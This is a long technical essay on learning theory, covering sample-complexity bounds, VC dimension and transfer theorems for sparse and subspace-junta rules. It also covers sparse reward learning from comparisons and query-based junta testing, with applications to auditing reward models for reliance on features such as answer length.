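Suppose a learner draws m labelled examples from a distribution D and picks a rule that gets all of them right. If the learner chooses from a finite list of rules, it is easy to bound how often the chosen rule will be wrong on further examples from D. A rule with an error rate above ε gets m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). With |H| rules on the list, the chance that any such bad rule fits all the data is at most |H| × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ once

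m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H| / δ).

With 1,000 yes-or-no features, there are 499,500 pairs of features and 16 possible rules for each pair, so at most about 8 million rules depend on two features or fewer. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 410 examples are enough. If the rules could use all 1,000 features in any way, there would be 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and the bound would require far too many examples to be useful.

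Counting doesn't work for rules with adjustable numbers, such as "longer than c words", because there are infinitely many of them. The VC dimension takes the place of the count. A class of rules shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points yes or no, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For "longer than c words" it is 1. These rules can label a single answer either way, but given two answers of different lengths, none of them says yes to the shorter and no to the longer. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in 1989 that, for some constant C,

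m ≥ C × (VC dimension / ε) × log(1 / (δε))

examples are enough.

Both bounds assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Later work on domain adaptation bounds the error on a different distribution by how well the rules in the class can distinguish the two distributions. But Aaronson and colleagues point out that this criterion can be far too strict. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, suppose every test photograph has a yellow pixel instead of a red one. A rule that uses only that pixel separates the two sets perfectly, so the bound gives no guarantee, even for a classifier that does not use the pixel.

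### The guarantee for sparse models

Aaronson and colleagues' theorem asks for agreement only on the features that matter to the comparison. Let f be the true rule and h the learned one, each depending on at most k of the n features, and let A be the set of features that at least one of them uses. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules allowed on any fixed choice of k features. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the learner needs on the order of

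m ≈ (d + k log n) / ε

examples. With high probability, every k-sparse rule that fits them all then has an error rate of at most ε. This holds on the training distribution and on every other distribution in which the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training. The remaining features can change in any way at all.

To prove this, we group inputs by their values of the features in A. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on those features, so within each group they either always agree or always disagree. The error rate is the total probability of the groups where they disagree. The training and test distributions give each group the same probability, so the error rate is the same under both, and the classic bound for the training distribution also holds for the test distribution.

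That argument does not require k to be small. If h used every feature, the condition would be that the test distribution equals the training distribution, and the theorem would reduce to the classic one. Sparsity makes the condition easier to meet, since at most 2k features have to keep their joint distribution. It also reduces the number of examples needed.

The joint distribution matters because a model can fail on new data even when the distribution of each feature is unchanged. Suppose half the answers are correct and half are long in both the training and test data. The correct answers are exactly the long ones in training, but exactly the short ones in the test data. A model that uses only length to predict correctness makes no errors in training and gets every test answer wrong.

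A preference for rules with fewer features wouldn't have prevented this, because "correct" and "long" each use one feature.

### The cost of not knowing which features matter

The k log n term is the price of searching for the relevant features. Aaronson and colleagues prove that the VC dimension of the whole class of k-sparse rules is at most

4d + 10k ln n.

There are at most nᵏ ways to choose the k features, and each choice gives a class of VC dimension at most d. If the combined class shatters N points, it produces all 2ᴺ labellings of them, so at least one of the smaller classes must produce at least 2ᴺ / nᵏ labellings. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most as many labellings of N points as there are ways to choose d or fewer of those points. This number is a tiny fraction of 2ᴺ once N is well above 2d. N therefore can't be much larger than 2d unless nᵏ is enormous,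 and the algebra gives the bound.

In the example with 1,000 yes-or-no features and k = 2, a pair of features has four possible combinations of values. The 16 rules for each pair label these combinations in every possible way, so d = 4 and the bound is 16 + 20 × ln 1,000, or about 154. This bound is loose, since the true VC dimension is at most 22. Shattering 23 points takes 2²³ rules, about 8.4 million, and the class has fewer than 8 million.

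The formula is more useful for showing how the bound grows. Increasing the number of available features from a thousand to a million raises the bound from 154 to only 292. Using more of them raises it much faster if the rules can combine them freely, because d is then 2ᵏ. With 1,000 available features and k = 10, the bound is about 4,800 for such rules. It is about 735 for rules that only add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, because d is then k + 1.

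### A perfect fit that fails completely

Suppose the true label is x₁, and a second feature x₂ is 0 in every training example. The rule "x₁ XOR x₂" gives x₁ when x₂ is 0 and the opposite of x₁ when x₂ is 1. Both this rule and the true one fit the training data perfectly, but if x₂ is 1 in every test example, the XOR rule gets them all wrong. The red and yellow pixels are an example of this.

The failure is consistent with the theorem. The learned rule uses x₂, so x₂ belongs to A, and the distribution of x₂ has changed. But an auditor who checked only the features that ought to matter would find that x₁'s distribution hasn't changed and wrongly expect the model to keep working. The auditor needs to know which features the learned model uses, including those that have nothing to do with quality.

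Knowing that the model is sparse is also not enough. The XOR rule uses only two features, so any guarantee for k = 2 has to account for it. A learner that always chose the rule with the fewest features would avoid this particular mistake, but the theorem covers every k-sparse rule that fits the data and does not determine which one a training method will find.

Some of the tests described earlier can also miss an XOR rule. If x₁ and x₂ are independent in the auditor's inputs and each is 1 half the time, the rule's output is uncorrelated with either feature, and the linear reliance on both is zero. Contrast pairs work better because changing x₂ alone always changes the output. But half the changes go up and half go down, so their average is also zero. The auditor has to look at how often the output changes, or by how much, as well as the average.

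Whether a rule uses few features depends on what counts as a feature. Aaronson and colleagues discuss a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue, so the riddle is why we should expect the next ones to be green. If the features are the type of stone and the time, the green rule uses one feature and the grue rule uses two, so sparsity favours green. Goodman replied that someone who grew up with "grue" as a basic concept would need to mention the date to define "green". The same objection applies to the XOR example. If we replace x₁ with a new feature u = x₁ XOR x₂, the bad rule depends only on u, while the true rule needs both u and x₂.

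Aaronson and colleagues assume that the world has a privileged set of features. They also extend the theorem to subspace juntas, which removes the dependence on coordinate axes, but the result still depends on the description when the change is nonlinear. For a reward model, the assumption can work against the auditor. Length is close to a basic feature of a text, whereas correctness depends on many of its words, so a preference for rules that use few features of the raw text may well favour length.

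### Partial overlap and noisy labels

Training and test data rarely agree exactly, even on a few features. Aaronson and colleagues account for this with the weight ratio r, which compares how likely events are in the two datasets. It is the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability among events that are defined by the features in A and have a test probability of at least ε. A model that is wrong on a share ε of the test data must be wrong on at least a share rε of the training data. Learning until the error on training data is below rε is therefore enough to keep the test error below ε, and it takes about 1/r times as many examples as learning to error ε.

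Suppose short correct answers make up 5% of the training data and 20% of the test data, and nothing else becomes more common by as large a factor. Then r is 0.25. To guarantee a test error of at most 5%, the learner must reduce the training error to 1.25%, which takes about four times as many examples as reducing it to 5%.

Because of the threshold ε, the guarantee can still hold when training misses a small share of the test inputs. Suppose 1% of test inputs are of a kind that never appears in training. For an event with a test probability of 5%, at least 4 percentage points then come from kinds of input that do appear in training, so r is about 0.8 if nothing else has changed. In the XOR example, x₂ = 1 never occurs in training and always occurs in testing, so r is 0 and there is no guarantee.

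The direction of the shift matters too. To adapt an example from Aaronson and colleagues, suppose the lengths of training answers are spread evenly from 0 to 500 words, while the lengths of test answers follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 words. At ε = 0.05, r is about 0.18. If we swap the two distributions, r falls to about 0.04, because the training data now contain very few of the longest answers.

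The first version of the paper assumed that every label follows the true rule exactly and left noisy labels as an open problem. A revised version covers them. The learner picks the k-sparse rule with the fewest errors on the training sample, and its test error is then at most

(opt + λ) / r + ε.

Here opt is the lowest error rate that any k-sparse rule achieves on the training distribution, and λ is the smallest sum of error rates that any single k-sparse rule achieves across the training and test distributions. The number of examples now grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε.

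For preference data, this bound is often too weak to be useful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, when two scores differ by 1, the judge picks the lower-scoring response about 27% of the time. If every pair had that gap, the best possible rule would have an error rate of 27%, and λ would be 0.54. Even with no change between training and testing, the bound would allow an error rate of 81%, which is worse than guessing. The learned model may do far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. When only 2% of labels are wrong, the bound is much tighter, at 6% plus ε.

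### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also used US census data from 2024 to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained on 81,451 people in California and tested on 58,797 in Texas, all from the 30 most common occupations in California. Turning each category into its own yes-or-no column produced 711 columns. Only 287 came from the features normally used for this task, and the rest served as possible distractions.

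The models are logistic regressions with an ℓ₁ penalty, which grows with the total absolute size of the weights and drives many of them to exactly zero. With a weaker penalty, the model uses more columns. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else, over five random splits of the California data.

| Columns used | California validation | Texas |
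|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.842 | 0.833 |
| 42 | 0.863 | 0.854 |
| 102 | 0.875 | 0.868 |
| 311 | 0.877 | 0.865 |
| 449 | 0.877 | 0.862 |
| 604 | 0.877 | 0.854 |
| 672 | 0.877 | 0.829 |
| 702 | 0.876 | 0.773 |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at 0.868 with about 102 columns and falls to 0.773 with about 702. Over the same range, accuracy on held-out Californians hardly changes. The California results alone would give no reason to think the last model in the table is much worse than the third.

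Aaronson and colleagues also measured how much each column's distribution differed between the two states. Beyond about 100 columns, the models began to include columns with much larger shifts, which is consistent with those columns having caused the fall. But they call this an association. They measured one column at a time, while the theorem requires the joint distribution of all the features in A, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

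The number of columns can't be the whole explanation either. Between the last two rows of the table, the model gains only 30 columns, but its accuracy in Texas falls by 5.6 points. Weakening the penalty also lets the existing weights grow, and larger weights cause larger errors when a column's distribution shifts. The way the columns were built may also have contributed, since a category found only in California became a column that is zero for every Texan.

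The experiment does support choosing the sparsest model whose validation score is within one standard deviation of the best, as an easy precaution. The best score was 0.8773, with a standard deviation of 0.0019 across the five splits. This rule would have selected the 102-column model, which only just falls within that range, without using any data from Texas.

### Learning a sparse reward from comparisons

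These theorems concern yes-or-no rules in general. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) study reward models directly in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of n known features, with at most k non-zero weights, and that judges choose according to Bradley–Terry or a similar formula. They measure error as the squared difference between the learned and true score gaps, averaged over the training pairs.

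With m comparisons and no sparsity, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to n / m. With sparsity, Yao and colleagues prove that it shrinks in proportion to

k log(n/k) / m.

With n = 2,048 features, of which k = 100 matter, k log(n/k) is about 300. If the constants were the same, sparsity would therefore reduce the number of comparisons needed by a factor of nearly seven. The rate is of the same order as for sparse regression on numerical measurements, even though each comparison gives at most one bit of information.

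The method that achieves this rate tries every possible set of k features, so the ℓ₁ penalty is a more practical choice. In general, Yao and colleagues guarantee only that the error of a model trained with this penalty shrinks like the square root of k log n / m. They prove the faster rate, k log n / m, under a condition that limits how strongly the features can be correlated in the training pairs.

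This condition requires that certain combinations of features, including "correctness minus length", vary enough across the pairs. The minimum is 0.5, on a scale where independent features give 1. Correctness and length don't meet the condition as stated, because at the correlation of 0.6 used earlier, this combination gives 0.4. A lower minimum would still work, but the bound would be weaker. With perfect correlation the figure is 0, and no amount of data from the same source can separate the two features.

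The error measure has the same limitation, because it covers only the training pairs. Yao and colleagues make no claim about other data, but when their condition holds, they also bound the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. It follows that if two responses have feature vectors at most L apart, the error in their score gap is at most L times the distance between the learned and true weights, wherever the responses come from.

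This result requires different conditions for generalisation from Aaronson and colleagues' theorem. Under their theorem, the learner may end up with the wrong features, but the test data must match the training data on the features used. This result lets the test data change freely within the allowed range, but the reward must be a weighted sum of listed features, and the training data must separate those features well enough to reveal their true weights.

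Yao and colleagues also tested the ℓ₁ penalty on real preference data. They trained only the final layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on two datasets. This layer turns 2,048 activations into a score. The penalty improved test accuracy by at least 3%. On one dataset, the trained layer used about 4.5% of the activations after 800 comparisons and 7.5% after 3,200. Some increase was expected because they weakened the penalty as the data grew, but these figures don't show that a fixed small set of activations is enough. When they trained the whole network, the improvement was 0.9%, which they took from the peak of a curve fitted to the accuracy at different penalty strengths.

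A final layer that uses few activations can still depend on many features of the text, because each activation may combine many of them. The test data also came from the same datasets as the training data. Higher accuracy there is good evidence that the penalty makes better use of scarce comparisons, but it does not show whether the reward model relies less on length.

### Training pairs that separate the features

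A developer can also create the missing variation by editing answers. If the answers in each new pair differ only in one genuine aspect of quality, the features that determine quality no longer vary together, and the conditions for recovering a sparse reward become easier to meet.

A 2025 theoretical analysis studies this in an idealised setting where every attribute of an answer is yes or no. The true reward depends on a few of the genuine quality attributes and on interactions between pairs of them, but the learned reward can also use any number of spurious attributes. The analysis concludes that an ℓ₁-based method recovers the true weights with an error that depends only logarithmically on the number of spurious attributes. The edits can be made without listing those attributes in advance.

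The key assumption is that editing a quality attribute leaves the spurious ones unchanged. This is often false for real text, as with the rewrites discussed earlier, so length and completeness may still increase together in the new pairs. The accompanying training method allows for this by adding pairs in which both answers are to a question unrelated to the prompt, labelled as ties. Since neither answer is relevant, the reward model learns not to prefer one for its length or formatting.

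Even if the assumption holds, the edited pairs don't show that length is irrelevant. Both answers in every pair have the same length, so any weight on length fits the data equally well. The method sets that weight to zero only because it chooses the solution with the smallest total weight. Similarly, the training data in the XOR example don't determine the effect of x₂, so its learned effect depends on the learner's bias toward simple rules.

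## What can a model express if it depends on only a few directions?

A preference for rules that use few features depends on how the auditor describes the input. Suppose an auditor records two features of a programming answer, the number of words of prose, a, and the number of words of code, b. A reward model that scores total length uses both. A second auditor records the total, a + b, and the excess of code over prose, b − a. These two numbers carry the same information as a and b, but the same reward model now uses only one of them.

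Apart from a change of scale, the second description is the first with its axes rotated by 45 degrees. With 1,000 inputs, a rotation can turn a rule that uses one input into a rule that uses all 1,000, each with a weight of about 0.03. An auditor who changed the inputs one at a time would find 1,000 tiny effects and might dismiss them all.

Aaronson and colleagues point out that the first layer of a modern network often applies an arbitrary linear transformation to its input, which can spread one relevant coordinate across many. So sparsity in the text doesn't imply sparsity in the activations, or vice versa.

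### Goodman's puzzle

Goodman's puzzle about "grue" raises the same problem for language. By the precise definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a stone is grue if someone examines it before some future time T and it is green, or if nobody examines it before T and it is blue. A stone therefore doesn't have to change colour to be grue.

Excluding words whose definitions mention a particular time, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed in the 1940s, rules out "grue" only if we start with "green" and "blue" as basic words. Suppose we start instead with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before T and green otherwise. Then "green" means "examined before T and grue, or not examined before T and bleen", which mentions a time. Each pair of words is defined from the other in the same way, so the form of the definitions doesn't single out "green".

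This is a serious objection to deriving "green" from sparsity alone. Aaronson and colleagues avoid it only by assuming that some features are privileged, such as the channels of sight and hearing. Given those features, sparsity explains why a learner should prefer green, but it can't explain why those are the right features.

Goodman's own solution relies on history. People have made many more predictions, successful or not, with "green" than with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched, and Goodman prefers the hypothesis that uses it when both fit the evidence. Auditors choose which features to test in a similar way, listing length and hedging partly because earlier audits did. This is sensible, but a reward model need not have learned the features that people have found useful, as the preference for triple spaces shows.

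### Counting directions instead of features

For linear changes of description, there is a cleaner solution, which is to count directions. A yes-or-no function f of n numbers is a k-subspace junta if

f(x) = g(Wx),

where W is a matrix with k rows and n columns, and g is a yes-or-no function of k numbers. The matrix computes k weighted sums of the inputs, and g uses nothing else. A rule that depends on total length, for instance, needs only the single row (1, 1) when the inputs are words of prose and words of code. A k-sparse rule is the special case in which each row of W picks out one coordinate. Rotating the inputs changes the entries of W but not the number of rows, and the same is true of every other reversible linear change.

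Aaronson and colleagues prove a transfer theorem for these rules that matches the one for sparse rules. Let the true rule be g\*(W\*x) and the learned rule g(Wx), both from a class F of k-subspace juntas. Let A be the set of all directions that combinations of the rows of W and W\* can produce, which has at most 2k dimensions. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the learner needs on the order of

m ≈ (VC dimension of F) / ε

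examples. With high probability, every rule in F that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε on any test distribution in which the projection of the inputs onto A has the same distribution as in training. In directions perpendicular to A, the inputs can change in any way.

The proof is the same as for sparse rules, with projections onto A in place of feature values. It works because replacing an input by its projection doesn't change Wx or W\*x. The extensions to partial overlap and noisy labels also hold.

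Many reward models fit this definition trivially. If the last layer is linear, the model prefers one response to another when w·(h₁ − h₂) is positive, where h₁ and h₂ are the two final activations. That choice depends on a single direction, whatever biases the model has. The activations are complicated functions of the text, so this doesn't limit how many features of the text the model uses. An auditor can read w from the network's weights, but A also includes the directions that determine which response is truly better, and the auditor can't read those from the weights.

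### One direction can carry everything

The transfer theorem is useful only if the VC dimension of F is finite. If g can be any function, the VC dimension is infinite, even for k = 1.

A single direction can give ten yes-or-no features the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. Each of the 1,024 possible combinations then has a different total, so for any rule on the ten features, some function g can compute the result from the total alone.

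The grue rule can also be written as a function of one direction. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues use, the stones are green emeralds and blue sapphires, and the grue rule swaps the two colours at T. If time runs from 0 to 1, T is 0.5, and sapphires are coded as 0 and emeralds as 1, then time plus twice the code places sapphires between 0 and 1 and emeralds between 2 and 3. The green rule predicts "green" from 2 upwards, and the grue rule can predict it from 0.5 to 2.5 because no stone falls between 1 and 2. Both rules depend on the same direction, so counting directions gives no reason to prefer green. The rules differ in g, which needs one boundary for green and two for grue.

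We therefore have to restrict g as well, but requiring g to come from a class with a small VC dimension isn't enough. Aaronson and colleagues show this with a square wave, a function that switches between 0 and 1 at every whole number:

g(z) = 1 if the largest whole number not above z is odd, and 0 otherwise.

Because g is a single fixed function, it can't label even one point both ways, so its VC dimension is 0. But the class of all rules g(w·x), where w can be any unit vector in a space of two or more dimensions, has infinite VC dimension.

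To prove this, we put m points on the first axis, at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2ᵐ, and choose any labels y₁, …, yₘ. We then rotate w until its first coordinate equals the binary fraction 0.y₁y₂…yₘ. The product of w with the i-th point is this fraction times 2ⁱ. Multiplying by 2ⁱ moves the binary point i places to the right, so yᵢ becomes the last digit before the point. The whole-number part is odd exactly when that digit is 1, so g returns yᵢ.

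For the labels 1, 0, 1, the fraction is 0.101 in binary, or 0.625. The three products are 1.25, 2.5 and 5, with whole parts 1, 2 and 5, which are odd, even and odd as required. The same construction works for any number of points. (It needs at least two dimensions because in one dimension, w can only be 1 or −1.)

Finding that a score depends on one direction therefore doesn't show that the score is simple. Projecting out that direction would remove the dependence completely, but measuring the shape of the dependence is harder. The best straight line through many cycles of a square wave is almost flat, so a linear measure of reliance would be close to zero. An auditor who moved an activation along the direction in steps of 2 would get the same output every time. Small, uneven steps would reveal the wave, and plotting the whole curve is a better check than reporting its average slope.

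A trained reward model is unlikely to contain anything so extreme. With 20 points, the construction requires an input of about a million and a direction set to within about a millionth. The length curves that auditors have reported, such as one that flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, are much smoother. But smooth functions can have the same underlying problem. Aaronson and colleagues cite two-layer networks that have infinite VC dimension with only two neurons in the first layer, even though their activation functions are smooth, bounded and always increasing.

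### Rules built from polynomials

A halfspace returns yes when a weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold. Halfspaces on k numbers have VC dimension k + 1. But a weighted sum of the entries of Wx is also a weighted sum of the original inputs, so applying halfspaces to Wx gives the halfspaces on all n inputs, with VC dimension n + 1 for any k.

A polynomial threshold function returns yes when a polynomial of degree at most p is positive, so its boundary can be curved. If we treat each product of up to p inputs as a new feature, the function becomes a halfspace in those features. With n inputs, its VC dimension is at most C(n+p, p) + 1, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This bound is 11 for cubics in two variables and about 168 million for cubics in 1,000 variables. The larger bound also holds for cubics in 1,000 variables that depend on only two directions,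 but it does not account for that restriction.

Aaronson and colleagues prove a much tighter bound for a broader class of subspace juntas. Each rule computes Wx, tests whether each of several polynomials is positive there, and combines the yes-or-no results with a fixed logical formula. Its VC dimension is at most

2(kn + t·C(k+ℓ, ℓ)) · log₂(12t(ℓ+1)),

where n is the number of inputs, k the number of directions, t the number of polynomials and ℓ their maximum degree.

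The first bracket is the number of parameters the learner can adjust, which are the kn entries of W and the C(k+ℓ, ℓ) coefficients of each of the t polynomials. The logarithm reflects how complicated the boundaries can be. Its factor of ℓ + 1 is there because each coefficient is multiplied by up to ℓ entries of W. The bound follows from a textbook theorem by Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett on rules that combine the signs of polynomials in their parameters.

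With n = 1,000, k = 2, ℓ = 3 and t = 1, the new bound is 2 × 2,010 × log₂ 48, or about 22,000. For a single cubic, the simpler argument above gives 168 million, which is about 7,500 times larger. A general bound for the same kind of polynomial rule, without using the restriction to two directions, is about 9.5 billion, but comparing against it exaggerates the improvement.

Of the 2,010 adjustable numbers, 2,000 specify the two directions and ten specify the cubic. Raising the degree to six increases the bound to about 26,000, and keeping the cubic but using four directions increases it to about 45,000.

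The class includes classifiers built from networks whose activation functions are piecewise polynomial. The most common example is ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a network might compute two weighted sums, apply ReLU to each and add the results with further weights. Two tests determine which units are active. For each of the four possible combinations, the score is a linear function of the two sums, and a separate test determines its sign. With two activation tests and four sign tests, the network fits the definition with t = 6 and ℓ = 1. Most language models don't fit it exactly, because their attention layers use exponentials.

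The square wave is not in the class because it has infinitely many boundaries, and no fixed number of polynomials can reproduce them all. If every input has length at most 1,000, only 2,001 boundaries matter, and Anthony and Bartlett's theorem gives a VC dimension of at most about 29,000 for n = 1,000. The infinite VC dimension therefore depends on allowing inputs of any length.

### The price of an unknown direction

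The polynomial bound grows in proportion to n, and no valid bound could grow more slowly, because even the simplest rules on one direction, which return yes when w·x is positive, can shatter n points. One such set has a point at distance 1 along each axis. The product of w with the i-th point is then the i-th entry of w, so choosing 1 or −1 for each entry can produce any labelling.

If the features come from a fixed list, the VC bound grows only with log n. A direction can point anywhere in n dimensions, so the learner needs about n numbers to specify it. The table compares the two VC bounds for cubic rules. For sparse rules, it uses the earlier bound of 4d + 10k ln n, with d = 11 and k = 2.

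| Number of inputs | Two features from the list | Any two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 182 | 22,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 320 | 22 million |

For 1,000 inputs and an error rate ε of 5%, dividing by ε gives about 3,600 examples for two listed features and 450,000 for two arbitrary directions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The preference datasets described earlier for SARM and SAFER have 80,000 and about 102,000 pairs, respectively.

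Some training methods do no better when the true rule uses only a few of the listed features. A learner is rotation-invariant if rotating the training and test inputs together leaves its predictions unchanged. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) points out that such a learner does equally well on every rotated version of a problem. Most of those versions aren't sparse, so the learner can't do better on the sparse one.

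*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes learning when the true score is a weighted sum of k out of n features. The inputs are independent and normally distributed, and each label is yes with probability σ(w·x) and no otherwise. Bradley–Terry comparisons have the same form if x is the difference between the two responses' features. If annotators could report the exact probabilities, slightly more than n examples would be enough to determine w exactly. With m yes-or-no labels instead, a rotation-invariant learner's average loss exceeds the lowest possible by at least the order of (n − 1) / m. Other learners can reduce this excess to the order of k log n / m. For n = 1,000 and k = 2, the two bounds are 999 / m and about 14 / m, if the constants are equal.

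Ordinary gradient descent on the weights, starting from zero, is rotation-invariant. Gradient descent on a network with a fully connected first layer is also rotation-invariant if the random starting weights favour no direction. Ghosh and colleagues get the better rate by writing each weight wᵢ as a product uᵢvᵢ and running gradient descent on u and v. The gradient for uᵢ is proportional to vᵢ, so small weights grow slowly and large ones grow quickly, which favours solutions with few large weights.

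An ℓ₁ penalty also breaks the symmetry, because rotating w usually changes the sum of its absolute entries. Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that with this penalty, the number of examples needed to learn one relevant feature among n grows only with ln n. *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* (2012) points out that Ng's lower bound is valid only for learners with no penalty, although people often cite his work to show that the usual squared penalty does much worse. The result of Ghosh and colleagues does cover the squared penalty, since a rotation doesn't change the length of w.

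The gap can exist even without noise. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) considers the XOR of two unknown features among n yes-or-no features, with no errors in the labels. A rotation-invariant learner that sees at most n / log² n random examples is wrong at least 3% of the time on average, whereas the sparse bound on the number of examples grows only with log n.

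These lower bounds don't directly apply to fine-tuning a whole reward model, because training usually starts from a pretrained language model whose weights already favour some directions. The bounds are more relevant to training a new final layer from zero on fixed activations, although real activations may not be normally distributed. Yao and colleagues found that an ℓ₁ penalty improved accuracy when they trained only the final layer, as this theory would predict if a few activations carry most of the information about preferences.

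## How many examples or queries does it take to find the features a model uses?

The bounds in the last two sections cover how many examples it takes to determine a rule, but not how long it takes to find the rule that fits them. Both the number of examples and the time depend on whether an auditor can only collect scored answers or can also choose which answers to score.

Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no features describe an answer, and each is present half the time, independently of the others. A reward model approves an answer when an odd number of three particular features are present, a rule called a three-bit parity. If you know two of the three, the chance of approval is still 50%, because it depends on the third. So no single feature or pair of features correlates with approval, and an auditor with only scored examples must search among 166,167,000 triples.

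An auditor who can choose inputs has far less work to do. The auditor takes one answer that the model approves and one that it rejects, lists the features on which they differ, and gives the first answer the second one's values for half of those features. If the model now rejects the first answer, that half contains a relevant feature. Otherwise, the other half does. Repeating this halving about ten times narrows 1,000 candidates to one. The auditor then draws new pairs that agree on every feature already found and repeats the search. Finding all three features takes about 40 queries on average.

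### Learning from examples alone

Finding the features in the parity takes few examples but can take a lot of computation. A wrong triple predicts each random example correctly half the time, so after 40 examples the chance that any wrong triple still fits is less than 1 in 6,000. With 1,000 features, a computer can check all 166 million triples quickly, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, far too many to check.

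Trying every set of k features out of n takes about nᵏ steps. *Learning Juntas* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2003) reduced this to about n^(0.7k), ignoring factors that don't involve nᵏ. For ten features among 1,000, that cuts 10³⁰ steps to 10²¹. Whether a faster method exists is a famous open problem, which the computer scientist Avrim Blum posed in 1994. Blum's *Open problem* offers $1,000 for an algorithm that learns any rule on log₂ n of n features in polynomial time from uniformly random examples.

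Their algorithm works because every rule that depends on k features either correlates with the parity of some set of fewer than about 0.7k of them, or is a sum, modulo 2, of products of at most about 0.3k features each. The algorithm checks all the small parities for a correlation. It also treats the presence of each possible product in the sum as an unknown, so each example gives one linear equation, and it solves these equations. Gregory Valiant lowered the exponent to about 0.6k in 2012. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) still describes finding a much faster algorithm as a major open problem.

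A pure parity is one of the easy cases, because its equations involve only the 1,000 original features and can be solved with slightly more than 1,000 error-free examples. Blum's candidate for a hard rule XORs the parity of one group of features with the majority vote of another. The majority vote prevents the rule from being solved as linear equations in those features, and the parity hides the correlations between individual features and the output.

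Most rules are much easier. Mossel and colleagues show that if adding a feature can only help, or can only hurt, each relevant feature correlates with the output. The same is true of nearly all randomly chosen rules once k is fairly large. If a reward model simply adds bonuses for length and confidence, and the features are independent, both will correlate with the reward. A trained reward model seems unlikely to compute an exact parity, but one that rewards lists in how-to guides and penalises them in casual conversation could show no average preference for lists.

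Unbalanced data also help. If each feature in the parity example is present 60% of the time instead of 50%, each of the three relevant features has a correlation of about 0.04 with approval. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests, an auditor needs roughly 16,000 examples for an 80% chance of detecting any one of these features. Mossel and colleagues prove that such correlations appear for almost every choice of frequencies if the features are independent, but the correlations can be too small to measure in practice.

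Many audits use only averages, such as correlations between features and scores. For these methods there is a proven limit. If an auditor computes q averages over uniform data, and can rely on each only to within τ, learning every rule on k features requires

q / τ² ≥ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k features. For three features among 1,000 and τ = 0.1, that means at least 1.7 million averages. Solving linear equations escapes the limit because it uses the individual examples.

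### Testing whether a model uses few features

An auditor who can query the model can learn a rule on k features by finding them one at a time and then trying all 2ᵏ combinations of their values. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), learning with queries takes time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ when the data is uniformly distributed, while the fastest known methods without queries take time roughly equal to n raised to a multiple of k.

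An auditor who only wants to know whether the model uses few features can skip the 2ᵏ combinations. A model is ε-far from every k-junta if each rule on k features disagrees with it on at least a share ε of inputs. A test must accept every k-junta, and reject every model that is ε-far from all of them, with probability at least 2/3. Fischer, Kindler and colleagues showed that the number of queries need not depend on n at all, a result that Blais, in *Testing Juntas*, calls remarkable. Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, then reduced the number to the order of k/ε + k log k. Without a refinement for very long feature lists, the method is short:

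1. Draw two random inputs and make them agree on the relevant features found so far.
2. If their outputs differ, use halving to find another relevant feature.
3. Reject the model after finding k + 1 relevant features. Accept it if 12(k + 1)/ε pairs pass without that happening.

For k = 10, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 features, this takes at most about 2,750 queries. For a million features, the maximum rises to about 2,860, because only the halving takes longer. The refinement removes this increase by searching over random groups of features. However, for these values of k and ε, the proof uses 10³⁴ groups, so almost every feature on any real list would be alone in its group, and grouping would not change the search.

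Blais allows the output to be any of a finite set of values, so the method also applies to scores. But almost any edit changes a reward model's score slightly, so the test would count almost every feature as relevant. An auditor would have to round the scores or record only which of two answers scores higher. The guarantee also doesn't cover models that are only close to a k-junta, which may well include a trained network that relies heavily on five features and slightly on thousands.

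Very rare dependence takes more queries to find. For reliance that changes one answer in 10,000, k/ε is 50,000 when k = 5. *Classes Testable with $O(1/\epsilon)$ Queries for $\epsilon$ Below an $n$-Independent Threshold* (2026) gives a test that needs on the order of k2ᵏ + 1/ε queries, which is about 10,200 here if the constants are equal.

### When the features are not independent

Blais's guarantee requires independent features, although they need not be equally common. But in real answers, length, detail and formatting are correlated. The distribution-free version of the problem allows any distribution D, including one the auditor doesn't know. The auditor can draw inputs from D and query the model on any input.

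Chen, Liu and colleagues proved in *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018) that on the order of k²/ε queries are enough, up to logarithmic factors. In the simplest version of their method, the auditor draws an input from D and flips a random subset of the features not yet known to matter. If the output changes, a binary search over the flipped features finds one that matters. Bshouty reduced the number of queries to the order of k/ε, again up to logarithmic factors, in *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019). Unlike the earlier test, this one can occasionally reject a true k-junta.

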